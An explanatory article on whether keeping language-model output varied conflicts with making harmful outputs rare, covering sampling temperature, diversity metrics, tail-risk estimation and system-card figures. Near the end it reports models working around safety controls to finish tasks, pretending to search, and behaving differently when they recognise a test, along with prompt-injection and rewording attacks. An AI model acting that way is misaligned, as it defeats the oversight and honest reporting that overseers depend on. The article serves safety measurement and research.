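# Whether preserving output diversity conflicts with reliably avoiding rare harmful outputs

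## What is the conflict supposed to be?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a prompt. It chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt usually produces different text each time. Many users value this variety. A writer who asks for ten story ideas, for example, wants ten different ones. Developers want harmful responses, such as working instructions for a weapon, to be so rare that they almost never reach anyone. Some researchers think these goals conflict, because the training that makes a model safer also makes its outputs less varied, and a model that keeps its full range of outputs can still produce some dangerous ones.

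Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "variety" and "harmful" mean, and on how a model produces one response rather than another.

### How a model produces a response

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "the cat sat on the mat", which splits into six tokens. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text it has produced so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

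The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes in the standard way:

π(y | x) = π(y₀ | x) × π(y₁ | x, y₀) × π(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₀, y₁, y₂ are its tokens in order. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 comes up 2% of the time. The *output distribution* for a prompt lists the probability of every response the model could give.

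*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents this distribution as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token and each leaf is a finished text. The polite assistant that users meet corresponds to certain paths through the tree, while refusals, other personas, gibberish and harmful responses lie on other paths. The last step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero, so every text is possible unless the software discards improbable tokens before sampling. Reliably avoiding harmful outputs therefore means making their probability tiny.

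Operators can change how tokens are drawn without changing the model. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, and a setting called *temperature* flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Training changes the tree itself. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. If a user asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions, because text often goes on that way. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, people's preferences between responses, and rewards for good results. This moves probability from some branches to others, and the dispute is about which branches lose it.

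### Variety of what?

*Output diversity* is how much responses to the same prompt differ, whether in wording, meaning or viewpoint. Responses can easily differ in one of these ways but not the others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from 18 models on 25 measures. On its scale, 1 means that two different models resemble each other as closely as two responses from the same model do, and 0 means that they are no more alike than randomly paired responses. The models scored 0.905 for overall meaning but only 0.341 for overlap in exact wording, as measured by BLEU. They were largely giving the same answers in different words, which a study of wording alone would have missed.

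Viewpoint is harder to isolate, because people can phrase one opinion in many ways and surround it with pleasantries. *More Is Not More* (2026), a paper on opinion diversity in simulated discussions, uses a language model to extract the individual opinions from each response before comparing them, so that remarks such as "I agree with your point" don't distort the result.

Views can also vary across many responses or within a single one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) illustrates this with contested yes-or-no questions. The base version of Meta's Llama 2 mostly answered "yes" on some tries and "no" on others, while the assistant version mostly gave both sides in one answer, and gave much the same answer every time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines *distributional pluralism* as matching some population's spread of answers, and *Overton pluralism* as setting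 out the whole range of reasonable answers. Someone who asks Llama 2 once will probably learn more from the assistant, but someone who asks a hundred times, hoping for a hundred different texts, will do better with the base model. Whether post-training "reduced diversity" here depends on which of these users one has in mind.

### Two ways to put a number on it

The commonest measure is *mean pairwise distance*. A separate model turns each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The distance d between two responses is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) gives the usual formula for the average over all pairs of n responses:

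D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × (sum of d over all pairs)

The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, gives instead an effective number of distinct responses. It starts from a grid K of the similarities between every pair, with 1 for identical responses and 0 for wholly different ones. Dividing the grid by n and taking its eigenvalues yields numbers λ that add up to one, and the score is

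VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time and, for simplicity, that two metaphors count as identical if they use the same image and as wholly different otherwise. Each nonzero eigenvalue is then the fraction of the metaphors that use a particular image.

| Images in the four responses | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| river, river, river, river | 0 | 1 |
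| river, river, river, thief | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| river, river, thief, thief | 0.67 | 2 |
| river, thief, sculptor, candle | 1 | 4 |

The two measures diverge in larger samples. If a hundred responses divide evenly among ten images, the mean pairwise distance is 0.91. With twenty images it rises only to 0.96, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures and advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They rank the Vendi score second overall, behind graph entropy. Their tests used simulated data and sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking may not fully apply to a few dozen responses to one prompt.

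A diversity score is unreliable if the similarity measure behind it is poor. When Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of responses, embedding similarity correlated only moderately with the ratings of meaning (0.417, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and not significantly with the ratings of form (0.140). The choice of similarity measure can even determine the finding. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The Vendi scores for meaning are close, at 89.0 for the people and 83.8 for the models, but for style the people's score is about twice the models' (3.3 and 1.57). The choice of baseline also matters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the sameness in one prominent study arises because the responses answer the same prompt,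 though some remains after they allow for this.

Rare responses hardly change these scores, and for the question of rare harm this matters more than the scores' accuracy. If 99 out of 100 responses use the river and one uses the thief, the mean pairwise distance is 0.02 and the Vendi score is 1.06. A response that appears once in a million draws could vanish from the distribution without visibly changing either score, so a diversity score is almost no help in determining whether the distribution contains such a response.

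### Why people want variety, and why rare harm matters

The reasons for wanting variety differ by use. For creative work, a model is of little use if it answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke, an example from *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). On questions of value, a model that always returns the same opinion gives it to a great many people. On hard problems, repeated attempts help more when they try different strategies. Rios-Sialer argues for preserving rare outputs in particular, because unusual ideas contribute to innovation and the experiences of small or marginalised groups are uncommon in training data. A model that drops improbable outputs loses these first, but harmful responses are also improbable in a model with safety training.

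Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the quantity at stake. Take a prompt c, and a judge h that labels each response x as harmful (1) or harmless (0). The *harm probability* of the prompt is the chance that one response, drawn from the model's output distribution, gets the label 1:

Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1]

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity, under the name "elicitation probability", for any behaviour a tester cares about. It is defined for a single prompt, and a stricter judge gives a higher number for the same model.

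Small probabilities of harm matter because models answer so many prompts. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, it will produce one harmful response a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%; some days will have none and others two or three. (A footnote by Angell and colleagues equates this chance with the average, which is a good approximation only when the average is far below one.) The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which would mean 2,500 harmful responses a day at the same rate. In practice, the probability varies between queries. A request for a soup recipe carries almost no risk, and Jones and colleagues note that much of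 the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A tester who samples a thousand responses, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will see nothing harmful 99.9% of the time. *Tail risk* is the risk from harmful responses that are too improbable to appear in ordinary testing.

### Dhingra's version of the conflict

Dhingra (2026) states the alleged conflict most plainly, in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*. Dhingra places model behaviour on a line from homogeneous, where responses agree, to heterogeneous, where they differ, and argues that whether a point on the line is good or bad depends on the purpose. Variation mostly means error in answers to factual questions, but users want it for creative work and brainstorming. Fair representation of social groups also calls for variation, because sameness amounts to erasure. Sameness is desirable for safety, because a model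 should decline to explain how to make a weapon however the user phrases the request. One model has to serve all four purposes, and training for any of them changes the whole output distribution, so Dhingra concludes that improving a model for safety can make it worse for creative use.

Dhingra's worked example is the query "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Safety requires uniformity, since no response should suggest a dangerous dose or an unverified treatment, but usefulness requires variety, since a person in pain wants to hear about medicines, therapy and other options. Dhingra's ideal response meets both requirements, which is possible because they apply to different parts of the answer. Every response can leave out dangerous doses, even if one begins with physiotherapy and another with medication. However, the example doesn't require diversity across responses, because a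 model that gave everyone the same full list of safe options would also meet both requirements.

Dhingra's account of safety also covers two different requirements: refusal, which excludes certain outputs, and compliance, which demands particular ones, as when a company wants its chatbot to give every customer the same answer to the same question. Compliance this strict rules out variety in the answer by definition. But the worry about rare harmful outputs concerns exclusion, and a ban on some responses leaves open how probability spreads over the rest. Dhingra's paper is a conceptual framework and does not address how sampling and training produce variation. It shows that people want opposite things from a model for different purposes, but not that a model cannot supply them.

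### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says that safety and diversity conflict may mean that the conflict is *logically necessary*, so that no output distribution could have both the variety people value and a negligible probability of harm. This is a claim about which distributions exist, so it can be tested mathematically. For a given prompt, one distribution with both properties would refute it, even if nobody knew how to train a model to produce that distribution.

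Others mean that *current methods* produce the conflict. Rios-Sialer, for example, writes that today's post-training reduces diversity and that ways to make AI safe without making it uniform remain understudied, which leaves open that such ways exist. Only experiments can settle the matter, and they have to separate the effects of safety training from those of other post-training. Dhingra reports that researchers widely attribute the loss of creative variety to post-training "driven by safety objectives". But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a format and please the people who rate its answers, and any of these might narrow its output even without safety training.

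The conflict may also arise for only some prompts. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types according to what kind of variety, if any, a user would find meaningful. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so users lose nothing if every response is the same. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, and a request for a riddle has no fixed set of answers, but a harmful response to either is unlikely. A conflict arises only when people want varied responses to a prompt and some of the responses that variety brings would do harm. The chronic-pain query may be such a prompt. Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off other researchers report between diversity and quality may come from applying a single idea of each to every task. Something similar may also be true of diversity and safety, but their argument doesn't show this, because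 a response can be excellent by their measures of quality and still be dangerous.

If the conflict is necessary, a developer would have to choose how much variety to give up for how much safety. If it comes from current methods, better ones might remove it. And if it affects only some prompts, a developer could restrict variety only on those, provided there is a reliable way to identify them.

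## How often do safety-trained models produce harmful outputs?

Developers commonly test a model by giving it a few hundred harmful requests and judging one response to each. Many models do well on such tests, but each response is only one sample from the output distribution, and a model that refuses a request today might comply on the five-thousandth attempt. To find out how often this happens, Angell and colleagues gave each model the same requests ten thousand times.

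### Asking ten thousand times

Their 313 requests come from StrongREJECT, a public collection of prompts that a model should refuse. One asks for help with an email that would trick people into giving away their banking details. None uses a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers tested five models that anyone can download. All are small by the standards of 2026, and their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Another language model scored each response at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

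| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave only one harmful response in the greedy test, but with repeated sampling it gave at least one for 56 of the 313 requests.

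These are percentages of requests, not responses. One harmful response in 10,000 puts a request in the right-hand column, so Llama-3.1-8B could reach 74% while refusing almost every time. The comparison changes both the decoding and the number of attempts, so it can't isolate the effect of temperature. It does show that a model can pass a one-response test on a request and still have a probability of harm well above zero.

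Tests with few samples per request can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

### The judge gets ten thousand chances too

Each additional sample is another chance for the model to produce a harmful response and for the judge to mislabel a harmless one. Suppose that a model never produces anything harmful, and that the judge mislabels one harmless response in 10,000, an error rate too low to notice in an ordinary test. The chance that the judge flags at least one of 10,000 responses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. It would therefore wrongly count about 198 of the 313 requests as producing harmful output, which is almost exactly the result for Qwen2.5-7B.

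Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for theirs. Their checks compare different ways of estimating a probability, and all of these methods use the judge's labels.

The table allows a rough check on how much false alarms could explain, because the same judge scored all five models on the same requests. If the judge flags every harmless response with the same small probability, that probability can't be much above 2 in 100,000. Otherwise, false alarms alone would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests observed for Olmo-3-7B. At 2 in 100,000, they would also flag about 18% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B. To reach the observed 74%, about 68% of the requests would still need at least one response that really was harmful.

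The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that errors are uniform. A judge is more likely to mislabel a hesitant half-answer than a flat refusal, and Llama may write more half-answers than Olmo does. The scoring rules add to the doubt because the grades between 1 (no useful help) and 5 (the fullest possible help) cover partial help that may be vague or incorrect. If 0.75 corresponds to a grade of 4, as the five levels suggest, some of the responses counted as harmful are incomplete. In one example that scored 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then offered general steps for educational purposes, which may or may not help a forger.

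Random judge error therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. People could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading the flagged responses, starting with requests where the judge flagged only one or two responses in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

Measuring rare harms by direct sampling takes many responses. The experiment required 3.13 million from each model, and 10,000 samples per request are still too few to measure a harm probability much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with *importance sampling*, an established statistical technique for rare events. They draw responses from a different model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

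The correction is possible because both models can compute the probability of any given response. Call the original model's probability p and the other model's q. The procedure draws k responses from the harm-prone model, has the judge label each one, gives each harmful response a weight of p/q, and divides the sum of the weights by k:

Q̂(c) = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ; c) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here c is the prompt, xᵢ is the i-th response, and h is the judge's label, 1 or 0. A response that the harm-prone model produces a thousand times more often than the model being evaluated gets a weight of 1/1000.

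Suppose a prompt has only one possible harmful response. The original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the harm-prone model with probability 0.2. Out of 500 responses from the harm-prone model, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. If chance produces 110 harmful responses instead of 100, the estimate is 0.00011, still close. A tester who drew 500 responses from the original model would see no harmful responses 95% of the time and would estimate the probability as zero. In most of the remaining cases, the tester would see one harmful response and estimate 0.002, twenty times too high.

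The method works badly if the harm-prone model produces some kind of harm less often than the original model does. Suppose the original model has two harmful responses, each with probability 0.00005, and the harm-prone model gives the first with probability 0.2 but the second with probability only 0.00001. A sample of 500 responses from the harm-prone model will almost always miss the second response, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About once in 200 runs, the second response will appear with a weight of 5 and push the estimate to about a hundred times the true value. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run can be far off.

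For this reason the harm-prone model should stay close to the original. The researchers blended each original model with an altered version that refuses less often, using a tenth of the requests to choose the blend expected to give the steadiest estimates. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method also worked on ordinary leading questions, where the unwanted behaviour was flattery or invented facts, and it helped most where that behaviour was rarest.

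The agreement between the two methods is also indirect evidence that the judge's flags were not just random errors. If the brute-force flags had been random errors on refusals, at a rate of one in 10,000, then 500 or 1,000 samples from another model would usually have contained none, and the two estimates would have disagreed. Neither method would reveal systematic errors, such as the judge treating every vague answer as harmful.

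However, brute-force sampling is a poor reference for the rarest cases. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 suggest a probability of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful responses. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no direct sampling has confirmed figures that small.

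### A harmless change of wording

Each harm probability applies to one exact prompt, and users rarely phrase a request the same way. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

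These examples overstate the effect of an average rewording, because each is the worst of 25. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. For each of 100 requests, the researchers therefore drew 100 new responses to the original and 100 to the worst rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

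Some of the rewordings aren't quite equivalent to the originals. For instance, a sociologist could ask how xenophobic beliefs spread most powerfully. But real users vary their requests just as loosely, so a developer who knew the exact probability of a harmful output for one wording would still know very little about how the model would respond to the next user who wanted the same thing.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

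A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some of them will be riskier than the riskiest one in the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much riskier those prompts will be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, such as the worst flood in a century.

They start with the harm probability of each test prompt, even where no harmful response has appeared. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. For many kinds of distribution, the theory implies a regular pattern among the riskiest prompts, which in this case takes the form

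−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β).

The forecaster estimates the constants C and β from the ten riskiest test prompts and then extends the curve to larger n. Suppose that one prompt in ten has a harm probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁴. As n grows a hundredfold, the exponent halves from 8 to 4. Under the formula, it halves again with each further hundredfold increase, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a harm probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 10 million about 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts that produced no harmful outputs could therefore be enough to predict that a prompt in the larger set will fail about one time in ten.

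Jones and colleagues tested this on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

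Some forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large made little practical difference, but a developer can't count on that.

Most of these experiments also measured a proxy, the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, because sampling thousands of responses to each of 100,000 prompts would have taken too much compute. This proxy leaves out every other way of conveying the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled real responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the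 time. However, the test and deployment prompts always came from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for how people who want harmful answers change their approach when one fails.

### Estimating rare behaviour from outside

Importance sampling as described above requires access to a model's internal workings, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't provide. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RareTrap that requires only sending prompts and reading responses, and uses it to estimate how often a model's response is extremely long.

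RareTrap begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produced the longest responses, which sets a length cutoff. It makes small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the response below the cutoff, until it has 1,000 again. It then keeps the top tenth of the new set and repeats the process. Each round reaches behaviour that is ten times rarer than the last. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the responses in the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability that a random prompt would reach it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The process used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random ones would have produced about one such response. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

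The method may not transfer easily from excessive length, which wastes money but is not harmful, to harmful content. It approaches the rare event in steps, so it needs a measure that rises gradually. Length rises gradually, but many harmful answers come from a model that either refuses or complies, and a judge with five grades offers few steps in between.

The prompts are also artificial, since they are random 40-token strings built with the help of a smaller model. Using a different small model sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will encounter harmful outputs.

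### What a clean test proves

If a tester samples n responses and none is harmful, the probability of harm, p, may still be above zero. The chance of getting n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value of p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

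If none of 100 sampled responses is harmful, the probability of a harmful response could still be 3%. If none of 10,000 is harmful, it could still be 0.03%. To show that the probability for a single prompt is below one in a million, a tester needs 3 million responses with no harmful output. Testing all 313 StrongREJECT requests this way would take 939 million responses.

The bound also depends on how the tester distributes samples across prompts. If none of 300 responses to one prompt is harmful, the upper bound on that prompt's harm probability is about 1%. If the tester instead samples one response to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts and none is harmful, the same bound applies to the average over prompts of that kind, but an individual prompt among them could still produce harmful output half the time. Varying the prompts improves the chance of finding such cases.

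The rule also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. False alarms make it almost impossible for a very long test to finish with no flagged responses, however safe the model is.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can also measure how often a model responds harmfully to the prompts those users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A judge labels these responses, and the share labeled harmful is the forecast of the model's rate of harmful responses after release. Once the model is released,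 the researchers apply the same judge to real traffic to check the forecast.

The simulation was tested on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. It was compared with OpenAI's usual set of "challenging prompts", which had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation's forecasts of the actual rate were usually within a factor of two to five.

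The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for a behavior in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate for most of the rates that changed substantially.

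The post-release measurements are among the few published figures on harm in ordinary use. They cover ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data and leave out business customers and conversations with attachments.

| Disallowed content, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
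| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rates don't fall steadily from one model to the next. Help with non-violent wrongdoing became less common, but sexual content, hate and extremism were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5. Each figure depends on both how often people ask for something and how often the model provides it, so a change in users' requests can change the figure too. "Disallowed" content is anything that violates OpenAI's policies, which includes much that is far less dangerous than instructions for a weapon. Errors by the judge could also explain the lowest rates. If it wrongly flagged 4 harmless responses in 100,000, that could account for the entire self-harm figure.

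A test can miss failures that occur in real use. In the extremism row, all four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts, but in real use the rate for GPT-5.4 was almost six times that for GPT-5.2. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 65,000 ordinary conversations without a failure to rule out a rate of 4.6 per 100,000.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are, and increasing a conventional test's sample size doesn't change this. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real traffic.

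Simulations can still miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers searched about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and set their detection limit at about 1 in 35,000. The 3/n rule would give about 1 in 230,000 for the same sample. Their limit is looser because they assumed that an audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

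### Frontier models in 2026

For the most capable models, most public evidence comes from *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports fewer failures than for the previous model on most tests. But the developers built the main tests from difficult cases, and according to the card, the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. They also ran these tests without the filters that protect the public version. The results may therefore overstate how often a typical user would encounter failures, and they don't estimate that rate directly.

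In a *prompt injection* attack, a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model. According to the card, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. This still leaves 21 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt were independent and had that average chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks spread over several messages, OpenAI does score repeated attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n of them. In an update to the card, OpenAI adds that observing no failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

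Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, shows that newer models can be less safe on some measures. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. While monitoring its own use of the model, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes worked around safety controls to finish a task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which would be fewer than 100 cases a day at a million completions a day.

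*Section 8*, a third party's summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single, clearly harmful requests, which means it failed on about 216 in every 10,000. That failure rate is far higher than the rates in ordinary ChatGPT use, as expected, because every prompt in the test asks for something the model should refuse.

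The size of a test limits how low a harm rate it can establish. Jones and colleagues say typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of prompts. A model that gave no harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, each tried once, could still have an average harm probability of 0.3%, or 3,000 times one in a million.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that passes 99% of a test might fail on every prompt 1% of the time, or it might always fail on one prompt in a hundred. In the first case, any prompt in the test can produce a harmful output if enough people send it. In the second, a developer could deal with the failures by finding and blocking a few prompts.

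## Does more random sampling produce more harm?

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied text from a model, because it requires no retraining. It makes improbable tokens more likely, and in a model with safety training the tokens that begin a harmful response are usually improbable. A higher temperature therefore often increases the chance of harm on individual prompts, but its effect on a model's average rate of harm is less regular, and it can even lower that rate.

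### What the formula does to rare tokens

The software applies temperature each time it draws a token. It raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, which brings them closer together, and a temperature of 0.5 squares them, which moves them further apart. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

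Suppose a model begins its response to a dangerous request with either a refusal or a harmful opening, and the harmful opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose it begins a poem with one of two harmless openings, which have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Temperature changes the probability of the less likely opening in each pair as follows.

| Temperature | Harmful opening | Less common poem opening |
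|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 6% |

In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 makes the harmful opening ten times rarer, while the second poem opening only falls from 20% to 15%. The poem opening falls so little because it is fairly common. A harmless opening with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would also become ten times rarer, even though it might begin a more original poem than either of the common openings.

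The example also understates how much high temperatures can increase harm, because real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. If the 1-in-10,000 chance of harm is split evenly among a thousand tokens, a temperature of 2 raises their combined probability to about 24%, compared with 1% for a single harmful token.

### Cutting off the improbable tokens

Most tokens in that long tail are out of place rather than harmful, so text at high temperatures tends to break down into nonsense. Truncation methods prevent this by discarding improbable tokens before each draw. They differ in where they put the cutoff, as Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) explain in *XTC*. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a set share, such as 90%. *Min-p* sampling sets the cutoff at a fixed fraction of the most probable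 token's probability. With a min-p setting of 0.1, the cutoff is 5% if the leading token has a probability of 50%. If the leading token has only 4%, because many words would fit, the cutoff drops to 0.4%.

An adaptive cutoff like this lets users raise the temperature much further. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with its default top-p of 0.9. At temperature 1.5, 70.5% of the responses were garbled, and at temperature 2, 99.97% were. This is probably because high temperatures flatten the probabilities so much that it takes a great many tokens to reach a total of 90%, so top-p lets in most of the nonsense. When the researchers switched to a method with an adaptive cutoff, the text stayed coherent.

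Truncation can remove some harmful responses entirely. If the software applies a min-p cutoff of 0.1 after a temperature of 2, a token survives only if its original probability was at least 1% of the most likely token's, so the harmful opening in the example can't occur. But the cutoff applies to each token separately. A harmful response that depends on five tokens with a probability of 10% each has an overall probability of 1 in 100,000, and min-p would allow all five. Truncation also makes the remaining harmful responses more coherent, and therefore more useful to someone planning a crime.

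Sampling methods other than a higher temperature can also add variety. Weidmann's paper introduces one called XTC. When at least two tokens each have a probability above a threshold such as 10%, XTC sometimes removes all of them except the least probable, which steers the model toward a plausible but less obvious continuation. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, XTC increased the variety of word pairs by 13.5%, and a temperature of 1.15 increased it by 14.0%. The share of prompts on which the model followed its instructions exactly fell by 1.7 percentage points with XTC and by 8.8 with the higher temperature. At least for following instructions, how much performance drops when variety increases depends heavily on the sampling method.

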